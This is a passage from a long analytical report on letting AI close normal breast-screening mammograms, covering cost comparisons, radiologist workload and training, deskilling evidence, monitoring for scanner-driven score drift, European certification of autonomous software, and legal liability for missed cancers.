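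Some of the prices are also doubtful. The AI fee is the contest's prize money divided by the number of test mammograms. This gives $5.96 or $42.59 in 2020 dollars, neither of which has a clear connection to what a vendor would charge. The reading is priced at $167, but this appears to be the Medicare payment for the whole mammogram, including taking the images. The hospital has to pay for the imaging regardless of who reads the images.

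We can apply their prices to the invented population to see which inputs matter. The AI closes 60,000 of 100,000 cases, and a single radiologist reads the rest. Compared with the radiologist alone, the service finds 5 fewer cancers and makes 519 fewer false recalls. The first row uses their lower prices, and each of the other rows changes one input.

| Input | Saving from the split, $ million |
|---|---|
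| Lower prices throughout | 6.3 |
| AI fee of $42.59 instead of $5.96 | 2.6 |
| Missed cancer costs $1,157,866 instead of $756,156 | 4.3 |
| Prevalence of 0.127% instead of 0.7% | 9.4 |
| Radiologist would have found 17 of the closed cancers instead of 5 | −2.8 |
| Reading costs $40 instead of $167 | −1.3 |
| AI's misses cost twice as much as a radiologist's | −9.6 |

Any of the last three changes makes using the radiologist alone cheaper than this split, although a service could reduce the loss by letting the AI close fewer cases. The split saves money only if a reading costs more than about $62. A hospital that treated the whole price of a mammogram as the cost of reading it could therefore adopt a split that loses money.

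Ahsen and colleagues use a prevalence of 0.127%, which is the incidence in the broader population. Cancer was far more common among the screened women in the studies discussed earlier, so this figure makes closing cases look safer than it is in a screening programme.

Liability has such a large effect because it applies to all 21 cancers in the closed cases. The radiologist would have missed 16 of them anyway, but under the split those count as the AI's misses. If courts made hospitals pay 40% more for an AI's miss than for a radiologist's, the saving would disappear. Ahsen and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could use stricter liability to slow the move away from human decisions.

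A more basic problem is that Ahsen and colleagues use an average settlement as the price of a missed cancer. They define that price as an expected cost, which should allow for the women who never sue. If only one missed cancer in 50 led to a settlement, the expected cost would be about $15,000 per missed cancer. Reporting every mammogram as normal without looking at it would then miss all 700 cancers and cost the hospital $10.6 million, less than half the $23.2 million it would cost to have the radiologist read every mammogram, including follow-up tests and payments.

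No one would accept that policy, because the harm to the women is much greater than the hospital's legal bill. A screening service therefore has to count the harm of a late diagnosis and of a false recall, as it does when setting the threshold for closing cases. The calculation for full automation leaves out the same harms. If a reading costs $167, an AI as accurate as the radiologist would save $16.1 million by deciding every case. It could recall about 8,000 more healthy women and still cost the hospital less than the split.

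A cheaper AI would not change the choice between the split and full automation, because the fee applies to every mammogram under both, but a more accurate AI might. In random pairs of one woman with cancer and one without, the best contest algorithm gave the woman with cancer the higher score 85.7% of the time, compared with 93% for the AI in the Norwegian tomosynthesis study. The two tests used different images, so the figures are not directly comparable, but an improvement of that size would move the result towards full automation by reducing the errors that people now correct. A service can measure those errors on its own past cases before it compares prices.

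## Planning the work that remains for experts

The American cost comparison gave every reading the same price, but radiologists need much less time for a clearly normal mammogram than for a doubtful one. The AI mostly takes over the quick readings, so a service that plans its staffing by counting readings will overestimate the hours it frees.

### Why fewer readings free fewer hours

Suppose two radiologists read each of the 100,000 mammograms in the invented population. Each spends 30 seconds on a mammogram that the AI would close and two minutes on one that it would refer. The 60,000 mammograms that the AI would close take 1,000 hours in total, and the 40,000 that it would refer take 2,667. Letting the AI close the 60,000 removes 60% of the readings but only 27% of the radiologists' hours.

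The AI can also create work. The table adds invented amounts of this work, using the times that *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) assumed for Norway: an hour of one radiologist's time for each recalled woman, and five minutes for each case in a consensus meeting with an average of 2.5 radiologists.

| Change per 100,000 women | Radiologists' hours |
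|---|---|
| 60,000 cases closed, saving two 30-second readings each | −1,000 |
| 900 false alerts, two minutes each | +30 |
| 1,000 more cases in consensus meetings | +208 |
| 500 more recalls | +500 |
| Net change | −262 |

The service now saves 7% of its original reading time. Recalls could also fall. When Eisemann and colleagues recalculated PRAIM as if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal, they found 19.4% fewer consensus conferences and 15.0% fewer recalls than in the control group. At the Norwegian times, these reductions would save about 1,020 hours per 100,000 women, slightly more than the reading time saved by closing the cases. In AITIC, by contrast, the additional recalls would take about 700 hours. The effect on recalls can therefore matter as much for staffing as the number of cases closed.

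Measured reading times suggest that the invented figure of 27% is too low for some services. In PRAIM's AI group, the median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds for unclassified ones and 99 seconds for those with a safety-net alert. The average was 39 seconds for examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds for the rest, so closing the 59.4% tagged normal would have saved about 46% of the reading time.

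The gap can be much wider when the type of image also changes. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce mammography, DBT workload for radiologists?* describes a simulation in which readings fell by 72%, from 31,974 to 8,830, but reading time fell by only 30%, from 222 to 156 hours. This is most likely because the AI strategy used tomosynthesis, which takes longer to read, while the comparison used ordinary mammograms.

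A service also cannot count the time AI support saves on reading easy cases on top of the time saved by closing them. In *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time*, AI support shortened the average tomosynthesis reading from 41 to 36 seconds, and the reduction was largest, about 30%, for the examinations with the lowest scores, which are the ones an AI would close.

Some radiologists doubt that AI saves time. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says that detection and triage tools can in some ways slow radiology down, because radiologists have to track down every detection and decide whether it is real. Andrew Moriarity, a Michigan radiologist and self-described AI optimist, similarly says in Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains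 for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026) that AI gives him more decisions to make every day. Half of the 124 endoscopists surveyed in AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* thought the AI raised too many false alerts. These objections apply mainly to AI that adds marks to images an expert has to examine anyway, because a case the AI closes on its own leaves the expert no marks to check.

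Even a large saving in reading time may barely reduce a radiologist's total workload. Hovda and colleagues collected staffing figures from all 16 Norwegian breast centres, where 95 radiologists fill the equivalent of 70.7 full-time positions. Reading screening mammograms took 6.5 person-years in 2024, or 9% of their work. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save about 4.5% of their time. If AI instead decided 60% of cases without a human reader, the saving would be at most about 5.5%.

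By the same figures, a service could easily lose that time again. If recalls rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the further tests would take another 4.6 person-years, more than the 3.3 saved by replacing a reader. A recall rate of about 4.9% would cancel the saving. Hovda and colleagues assumed one minute per reading to avoid underestimating the work, but the measured average was 41 seconds. At that speed, a recall rate of about 4.3% would cancel the saving.

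### A worklist without the easy cases

In the invented service, the average reading takes 66 seconds before the split and two minutes after it. In a three-hour session, a radiologist used to read about 164 mammograms, one of which showed a cancer. Now the radiologist reads 90, one or two of which show a cancer. The radiologist spends more of each hour on difficult decisions and no longer has quick, normal mammograms in between.

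There is little direct evidence on how tiring it is to read an unbroken run of harder cases. The tomosynthesis simulation could not show how radiologists would perform if they read only the most suspicious 30% of examinations, and in MASAI, PRAIM and AITIC, radiologists also read the low-risk examinations. If reading only harder cases made each reading take 10% longer, the invented service would lose 267 of the 1,000 hours it saved by closing the easy ones.

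Many radiologists already work under strain. The American College of Radiology (ACR) reports that the share of US radiologists leaving the workforce each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022, and suggests burnout as a possible reason. The share had reached 2.0% by 2019, so the pandemic cannot explain most of the rise. Subspecialists were 37% more likely to leave than generalists, which is a reason for caution about dividing work between AI and radiologists in a way that makes the radiologists' work narrower and harder. However, subspecialists may leave for other reasons, and ACR did not study the effect of AI.

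A service can decide in advance how radiologists will use the hours that AI triage frees. In Norway, examining recalled women took 6.2 person-years, almost as much as reading the screening mammograms, so radiologists have plenty of work with patients that AI does not do. Alternating that work with shorter reading sessions seems a sensible precaution. If managers fill the freed time with more referred cases, radiologists will spend as long reading as before, but on harder cases.

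### How automation changes who can do a job

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, offer a theory of what happens to a job when a machine takes only some of its tasks. They treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks that each worker must be able to perform, some of which need much more training than others. If automation removes the easier tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise on average, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. If it removes the harder tasks, more people qualify and pay falls.

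Their main example compares two occupations that computers changed between 1980 and 2018.

| | Accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that computers took over | Mostly basic bookkeeping | Tracking stock and calculating prices |
| Tasks that remained | Solving problems in the accounts | Counting, weighing and stocking |
| US employment | From 1.62 to 1.11 million | From 0.54 to 1.48 million |
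| Hourly pay after inflation | From $13.07 to $18.17 | From $14.30 to $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 American occupations. They measured expertise by the specialised vocabulary in task descriptions, assuming that rare words found mainly in one field indicate expert work. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that gained tasks grew and those that lost tasks shrank, whatever their level of expertise.

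The theory assumes that when an occupation's work becomes cheaper, customers buy so much more of it that total spending rises. Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for the accounting clerks, which is that each clerk became more productive and employers did not need more accounting.

Automating part of a diagnostic service can decrease or increase the number of staff able to do the work that remains. Replacing the second reader with AI leaves fewer ordinary readings and more arbitrations, so fewer staff can do the remaining work in services where radiographers are not allowed to arbitrate. Autonomous eye screening allows clinic staff who could not grade a retinal photograph to carry out the whole screening examination.

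Closing normal mammograms is closer to the first example, but it need not exclude any radiologist, because they all read difficult mammograms already. It would mainly affect trainees and other staff who start with simpler cases.

### Why radiologists are still in demand

In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*) reports that employment has grown instead. American employers had 7,469 active advertisements for radiologists in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025. Advertised pay is lower, at around $500,000 for daytime work (Carey, *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns*). The number of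 radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023 according to ACR, and by about 10% over the past decade according to an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed.

Radiologists' pay and employment have risen together. Autor and Thompson's theory predicts that they move in opposite directions when expertise requirements change, so rising demand explains these figures better than AI having made radiology require more expertise. The figures are also weak evidence about the effects of letting AI close cases, because Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. About 30% of US radiologists used AI in their routine work in 2025, but their employers could not easily use it to replace them.

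Demand for scans has grown for several reasons. Older people have at least twice as many scans as everyone else, and the population is ageing. Issue Number One also quotes a health policy researcher who says busy emergency doctors find it easier to order a scan than to do a full examination. Fear of being sued encourages them to order more. AI has added to demand too, by making some scans faster and cheaper.

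Radiology caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. That would be enough to absorb a large gain in productivity. If AI cut the time per scan by 20% while the number of scans rose by 25%, the total work would be exactly the same:

0.8 × 1.25 = 1

The American College of Radiology (ACR) expects the shortage of radiologists to persist. It projects that the number of radiologists will grow by 20.9% by 2055 if they keep leaving the profession at the current rate and the number of training places stays the same. Over the same period, it expects demand for imaging to grow by between 17% (for MRI) and 25% (for CT).

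### Why this may not last

Growing demand can offset a 20% saving, but probably not the saving from an AI that does nearly all the reading and reporting. Jeff Chang, a radiologist who co-founded a company that sells reporting software, says in Imaging Technology News that reporting used to take 75% to 80% of a radiologist's day. If AI did all of it, each radiologist could handle at least four times as many scans. At the recent rate of growth, demand would take around 40 years to quadruple. Chang's figure may be high, and it would not apply to the Norwegian breast centres, where reading screening mammograms takes up little of the day. Still, the estimate shows why ten years of rising employment are weak evidence about how a much better AI would affect jobs.

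*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) uses the example of chess, where teams of people and computers were briefly better than either alone, until computers improved and human help became unnecessary. The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues similarly suggests that, with a newer AI, the best split of work between people and AI would be barely more accurate than full automation.

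Autor and Thompson expect doctors' pay to fall if AI takes over diagnosis, because diagnosis is among the most expert things doctors do. Nurses and physician assistants could then take on work that only doctors may do now, and rural patients might find it easier to get a diagnosis. An AI might first take the normal scans, so that radiologists' remaining work requires more expertise, as happened with the accounting clerks. It might later take the difficult scans, so that the remaining work requires less expertise, as happened with the inventory clerks.

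The payment rule, the question of who is liable for an AI's mistakes, procedures, and conversations with patients could all delay this. But governments can change payment rules, and Hinton has since explained that his 2016 prediction was only about analysing images. That narrower prediction looks much more accurate, since the AI in the chest X-ray experiment did better than most of the radiologists.

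Hospitals have to decide how many radiologists to train years before they know when AI will be ready. An American radiologist spends five or six years in residency, so someone who starts in 2027 will finish in 2032 or 2033. If hospitals had followed Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, today's shortage would be worse. It seems safer to keep the training places and put more procedures and patient care into the training than to cut places for an AI that may arrive late.

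### Whether experts lose skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument about automation and skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about operators of industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to do the rest, including taking over when the machine fails. But people lose skills they do not practise, and handling a failure takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned by running it by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience.

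A coarse-to-fine split avoids some of this, because radiologists still practise on the difficult cases. The danger is greater when AI helps with every case, or when experts mostly check its output. *Ontological deskilling* describes a similar concern that doctors may move from doing a task to supervising it, and lose the chance to repeat it and correct their mistakes.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done in the three months after, on days when the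 AI was off. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This could be a loss of skill, but other explanations are plausible. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. The later patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways Budzyń and colleagues could not adjust for. Busier doctors may also have spent less time looking, but the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The centres with the highest detection rates before AI also had the largest falls, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends.

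Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies they did with AI, which is also below the original 28.4%. A change in the patients or the pace of work could explain both falls. If AI was responsible, three months seems a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they may instead have paid less attention on days without AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of lost skill.

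Two other studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
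| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. But the study was too small to rule out a serious loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 colonoscopies performed in Japan with and without AI over three years. Detection without AI did not decline, and the doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve. A reply, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors without AI found more than twice as many invasive cancers, and suggests that AI may draw attention to trivial growths.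 Distraction seems unlikely to explain such a large difference, because invasive cancers are usually harder to overlook than small polyps. The study did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have had different amounts of cancer to find.

Overall, the evidence does not show that AI makes experienced doctors lose skill, but it gives a service good reason to check how its own experts perform without AI. The evidence also does not cover doctors who learned with AI from the start, the second generation that Bainbridge worried about.

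### Learning what normal looks like

*Deskilling dilemma* warns that trainees who see fewer common cases may not learn to recognise patterns. In breast screening, trainees would still have normal mammograms to learn from if AI closed some of them, because most of the mammograms it refers are also from women without cancer. In the invented service, this is true of 39,320 of the 40,000 referred mammograms, or 98.3%. Even if an AI closed 90% of examinations, as in one of the Norwegian simulations, about 94% of the rest would show no cancer.

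Trainees would no longer see the clearly normal mammograms, only those an AI flagged as suspicious, so they might form a distorted idea of healthy tissue. They might recall too many women if they later worked somewhere without AI or had to read every mammogram because the software failed. They would also have fewer easy cases on which to build speed and confidence.

AI support during training does not replace this practice. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but when they no longer had it, almost none of the gain remained after adjustment for differences between patients.

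Autor and Thompson expect professions to replace lost opportunities to learn with arrangements like apprenticeships and flight simulators. Radiology can do this readily because it already has residencies, and a service keeps the images it closes. The service could give trainees a set of closed mammograms from women whose later screens were also normal, mixed with cancers and referred cases. Trainees would read the images before seeing any AI output. Reading 2,000 of them at a minute each would take about 33 hours. Trainees would also learn each woman's outcome, which radiologists in ordinary practice often do not find out for years.

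Bainbridge argued that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely practise the work they might have to take over. A screening service can estimate part of the time this training would take. If 20 radiologists each read 500 archived normal mammograms a year at 30 seconds each, they would spend about 83 hours a year in total. That is about 8% of the 1,000 hours saved by closing cases, but almost a third of the 262 hours left after the extra alerts, meetings and recalls.

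## Monitoring the cases no expert sees, and who answers for them

An archive of mammograms closed by an AI is useful for training only if the women in it are healthy, and a screening service cannot easily check that. No radiologist reads these cases and records an opinion that could show the AI was wrong. If the AI missed a cancer visible on the mammogram, the service usually finds out when the woman notices a lump or a later screen detects it.

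Verification bias occurs when a test's result influences who gets the further examinations that would show whether the test was right. Here, it makes the AI look more accurate than it is. As with the records used for retraining, counting only the 555 cancers that the invented service finds at screening gives the AI a sensitivity of 100% instead of 97%.

Waiting reduces the bias but does not remove it. Suppose half of the 145 undetected cancers cause symptoms before the next screen. The service then knows about 617 cancers in referred cases and 10 or 11 in closed ones, which gives a sensitivity of 98.3%. This estimate is still too high, because the service knows about 91% of the cancers in referred cases but only half of those in closed cases.

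Treating every interval cancer in a closed case as a miss would overstate the number of misses. In the Norwegian data of Hovda and colleagues, an AI that closed half of the examinations would have closed those of 19% of the women who later had interval cancers, and one that closed 70% would have closed those of 34%. At similar rates, about 80 of the 300 interval cancers in the invented population would follow a closed case, but at most 21 of those women had a cancer on the earlier mammogram. To identify them, radiologists would have to re-read all 80 mammograms, preferably mixed with normal ones to limit hindsight bias.

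### Reading a sample of closed cases

A service can get an earlier answer by having radiologists read a sample of the closed cases. A 5% sample of the 60,000 contains 3,000 mammograms and, on average, about one of the 21 missed cancers. About a third of such samples contain none of the missed cancers.

If the audit finds no cancer in 3,000 mammograms, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the 60,000 closed cases would include 60 cancers, almost three times the actual number. That rate is also four times the risk at which a reading becomes worthwhile under the invented costs used to set the threshold.

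Even this assumes that the radiologist recognises every cancer in the sample. In the hypothetical service, a radiologist would find only 5 of the 21 cancers, so the audit is weaker than its size suggests.

| Share of closed cases read | Mammograms | Missed cancers in the sample | Cancers the radiologist finds | Chance of finding none | Hours at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,000 | 1.05 | 0.25 | 77% | 25 |
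| 20% | 12,000 | 4.2 | 1 | 33% | 100 |
| 50% | 30,000 | 10.5 | 2.5 | 3% | 250 |

A 5% audit that finds nothing therefore gives the service very little information. If a fault tripled the missed cancers to 63 and radiologists could find the same proportion of them, the audit would still have a 46% chance of finding nothing. Reading half of the closed cases would be more informative, but it would use a quarter of the 1,000 hours that closing them saved.

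Small audits are better at catching gross failures. If the AI closed 300 cases with cancers that any radiologist could see, a 5% sample would contain about 15 of them.

The service could make the audit more efficient by sampling more of the cases that scored just below the threshold, where missed cancers are more common. It should still choose some cases at random, because a fault might give cancers the lowest scores. Radiologists should read the sample mixed into their ordinary worklist, as with other low-scoring mammograms.

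### When the scanner changes

These audits matter partly because an AI that was once safe may not stay safe. Its scores depend on how the images look, and that can change overnight when a hospital replaces a scanner or the manufacturer updates the software that processes the images.

This happened in the Grampian region of Scotland, where researchers ran an AI on stored mammograms from 55,916 women. At the vendor's threshold, it would have recalled 48% of them. The researchers used local images to choose a higher threshold, and then noticed that the AI's monthly recall rate rose abruptly on four scanners, at a different time on each, from 8–13% to 24–39%. The AI had not changed, but each scanner had received a software upgrade. The first human readers recalled about as many women as before. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes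 one such upgrade, which changed the sharpness of the images in a way hardly visible to the eye.

In a service where the AI closes low-scoring cases, a rise in scores sends more mammograms to the radiologists, who will soon complain. A fall in scores is more dangerous, because the AI closes more cases and the service seems to be saving more work.

AI scores can be too low. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three scanner models. Overall, a threshold of 23 out of 100 best separated cancers from healthy cases.

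| Scanner | Median score | Examinations scoring 23 or more | Cancers found by radiologists that scored below 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 23.5% | 2 of 62 |
| GE | 8 | 22.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Philips | 3 | 5.0% | 12 of 33 |

According to an executive of the AI's manufacturer, most of the images used to train it came from Siemens, GE and Hologic scanners, which may explain the low scores on the Philips scanner. Giving each scanner its own threshold reduced the number of cancers missed on the Philips scanner only from 12 to 8. Blum and colleagues conclude that a service may have to stop using AI on some scanners.

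The study tested the AI as if it alone decided whom to recall. A service that used it to close cases without an expert would set a much lower threshold and miss fewer cancers, but the share of cases closed would still vary by scanner. Closing every examination that scored below 7, about half of the total, would close more than three-quarters of the Philips examinations and less than half of the others.

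A national programme may have many such differences. Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 British mammography systems, covering seven models, and found up to seven software versions in use for a single model. The radiation dose on Siemens systems ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard setting, and one centre used image processing that no other centre in the audit used. A threshold that suits the programme as a whole could easily be wrong for an individual scanner.

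### Checks that give an answer sooner

The quickest check is to track the share of cases that the AI closes. The invented service screens about 2,000 women a week and normally closes 60% of their cases, and chance alone will usually move the weekly figure by a point or two. A rise to 65% would be obvious within a week. For a single scanner that takes 100 mammograms a week, a rise to 65% would take about nine weeks to detect with confidence, but a rise to 75% would take only one.

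This check can miss the failure that matters most. If the AI suddenly gave every cancer a low score, the share of closed cases would rise only from 60.0% to 60.7%, because so few women have cancer. The number of cancers found at screening would eventually reveal such a failure, but smaller ones would take longer to detect. The service finds about 11 cancers a week, so it would take around eight months to distinguish a fall of one tenth from chance.

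A service can also keep a set of old mammograms with known cancers and run the AI on them regularly. This is a good test of a new version of the AI, because the images don't change, so any change in the scores must come from the software. But the test cannot detect a change in a scanner, because the stored images were processed before the change.

The service can check for scanner changes using the software version and processing settings already stored in each image file. Mackenzie and colleagues extracted this information, although manufacturers store some of it in different places. A service could compare each new image's settings with an approved list and send the image to radiologists if they differed. It could then collect enough mammograms to set a new threshold. About 2,300 would be enough to estimate the share of closed cases to within two percentage points, but they would include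 only about 16 cancers, so the service would also need mammograms from cancer cases at other sites with the same scanner and software.

Cancer registries provide a check that doesn't require anyone to read the images the AI closed. Blum and colleagues linked screening records to a regional registry through a unique identifier and found 15 cancers diagnosed within a year of a mammogram that radiologists had not considered suspicious. Many interval cancers take longer to appear. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* followed women for 39 months, slightly longer than the interval between screens in England. If the misses in the invented service tripled and nobody noticed for two years, the AI would wrongly close 84 more cancer cases in that time than at the original rate.

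The service should repeat these checks for different groups of women. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture* reports that an AI's area under the curve was 0.955 for women with the least dense breasts and 0.857 for those with the densest. Derek Nguyen, a radiologist quoted by Healthcare in Europe, says that few AI training databases are demographically diverse and that the FDA does not require diverse data for validation. An audit of closed cases does not help with small groups, because a group making up a tenth of the women would have only about two of the 21 missed cancers. It is more practical to gather past cancers from each group and count how many the AI would have scored below the threshold.

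### Switching the AI off

Monitoring protects patients only if a bad result stops the AI from closing cases. The service should decide in advance which results will stop it, because managers who depend on the saved hours may be tempted to explain away a warning. Either an unapproved software version or a known cancer that falls below the threshold could be enough to stop it.

Limits on the share of closed cases need more thought. If the service checks 20 scanners every week and reacts whenever one scanner's share is more than two standard errors from normal, it will have about one false alarm a week. With a limit of three standard errors, it will have about three a year but will take longer to notice a small shift.

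The service also has to be able to read the mammograms without the AI. If the invented service stopped letting the AI close cases, its radiologists would have to find 20 extra hours a week for double reading. A service that has already cut those hours might keep the AI running because it has no alternative.

By the time a warning appears, the AI will already have closed some women's cases. If the service holds normal results for a week, radiologists can read that week's 1,200 closed mammograms before any letter goes out. The service would need to explain the wait to women, but a week is short compared with the two or three years until the next screen.

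### Permission to close a mammogram

On 2 September 2026, Vara, the Berlin company whose software PRAIM used, announced European certification for an AI that can report clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), the company's press release on an investor's website, calls it the first breast AI certified anywhere to do this. At least one radiologist must still read all remaining examinations. The AI is certified as a Class IIb device under the EU Medical Device Regulation, a class MedTech Dive describes as medium to high risk. The certificate covers organised screening but not women who come to a clinic with symptoms.

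Vara credits the certification largely to its monitoring system, ATMON, which sets a threshold for each site and tracks changes in scanners, daily performance, cancer detection and recall. If any of these moves outside set limits, radiologists at that site go back to reading every case. Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, writes in a company post that every case in clinical use since 2019 has been tracked.

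ATMON covers many of the changes that caused trouble in Scotland and Switzerland, and the automatic return to full reading is a sensible safeguard. But neither the release nor Muff's post gives the limits or says how many cancers the AI could miss before ATMON reacted. A programme considering buying the system should ask for both.

The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* criticises Vara's evidence. Both the release and Muff's post cite PRAIM, but radiologists read every mammogram in that study, so it did not test the use that Vara's certificate now permits. Vara's *PRAIM*, the company's summary of the study, says that the result without those readings was simulated, but also introduces the figures as coming from a live screening programme.

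The criticism is fair, though the certificate may also rest on evidence that Vara has not published. The notified body, the private organisation that assessed the product, would have seen any such evidence, but The Next Web reports that Vara has not said which organisation this was. The closest prospective test of closing mammograms is still AITIC, which used a competitor's software.

Certification allows Vara to sell the product for this use but does not oblige any programme to adopt it. National guidelines still determine whether programmes can use it, and some rule out closing cases this way. Muff does not expect programmes to start immediately, and argues that guideline writers had no certified product to consider until now.

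The EU's AI Act will add a duty of human oversight. According to The Next Web, the EU has postponed this duty for AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028, though Muff writes that the Act already requires it. Vara presents ATMON as the way to meet this duty. An automatic switch may be faster than a person, but it hardly seems to count as human oversight unless someone is responsible for watching its signals and can act on them.

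Other companies are also starting to sell monitoring. Imaging Technology News' *Lunit Introduces AI Monitoring to Aid Breast Imaging Programs* (2026) reports that Lunit, which makes AI for breast imaging, developed its product for customers who wanted to check performance without separate studies or third-party tools. This is convenient, but a company has an interest in making its own AI look good. A programme should at least hold the scores and outcomes itself, so that someone else can repeat the analysis.

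The United States had no comparable product when Vara announced its certificate. The US category for triage and notification software covers products such as cmTriage. AuntMinnie's *CureMetrix wins FDA nod for mammo AI triage software* describes cmTriage as sorting the mammography worklist so that radiologists can read suspicious cases first. Software in this category can delay a radiologist's reading of a case but cannot replace it.

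Two American radiologists' organisations, the ACR and the RSNA, earlier asked the FDA to hold off on developing a route to approval for autonomous AI in radiology, including AI that identifies normal examinations (Ridley, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*). They argued that nobody had research-based criteria for showing that such software would work across different hospitals. The experience in Scotland and Switzerland supports that concern, although continuous monitoring now partly addresses it.

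More recent American decisions concern software that drafts reports. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the FDA gave its breakthrough designation to Aidoc's software for chest X-rays. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced the same status for another product in November. The designation can speed up the FDA's review but does not permit sale. A radiologist also finalizes each draft, so neither decision allows an AI to close cases.

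In Britain, the main obstacle to letting software close breast screening cases is the law that requires a person to sign every X-ray report, including those for mammograms. Retinal photographs are not X-rays, which helps to explain why Scotland can let software close cases in eye screening.

### Who answers for a missed cancer

When a radiologist overlooks a cancer, a court can ask whether a careful colleague would have seen it. If the software closed the case without a radiologist looking, the patient's lawyer would have to argue that the software was defective or that the service used it carelessly, for instance by ignoring a change in scores after a scanner upgrade.

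Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible for AI errors. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible and another 41% preferred to share responsibility with the manufacturer. Neither view fits a closed case well, because no radiologist was involved in the decision. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, an older review of the law in Britain and Ireland, found courts reluctant to hold developers liable. If that is still true, much of the responsibility for closed cases would probably fall on the hospital or screening programme.

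Experiments with mock jurors give some idea of how people assign blame when an AI and a radiologist both examine a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one by Michael Bernstein, who also led the chest X-ray experiment with invented AI results. More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist being sued for missing an abnormality, which was a brain bleed in one of the two stories.

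| What participants learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and its false omission rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The false omission rate is the share of an AI's negative results that are wrong. An audit of closed cases tries to estimate this rate, which is 21 in 60,000, or about 1 in 2,900, for the invented service. A service that has monitored its AI well could therefore have better evidence to offer a court. But the experiment did not include a scan that only an AI had examined, and jurors might be less forgiving if no person had looked.

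The last row matters for the referred cases. If a radiologist misses a cancer in one of them, a lawyer could present the AI's referral as a warning that the radiologist ignored. The invented service has 124 such missed cancers. It would have to explain that the AI refers 40% of all mammograms and that 98.3% of those show no cancer, so a referral is very weak evidence of disease.

Fear of this argument could affect the whole division of work between AI and radiologists. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, who worked on both juror experiments, says that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients undergo unnecessary tests as a result. If radiologists recalled more healthy women for this reason, the extra work could use up the hours saved by letting AI close cases.

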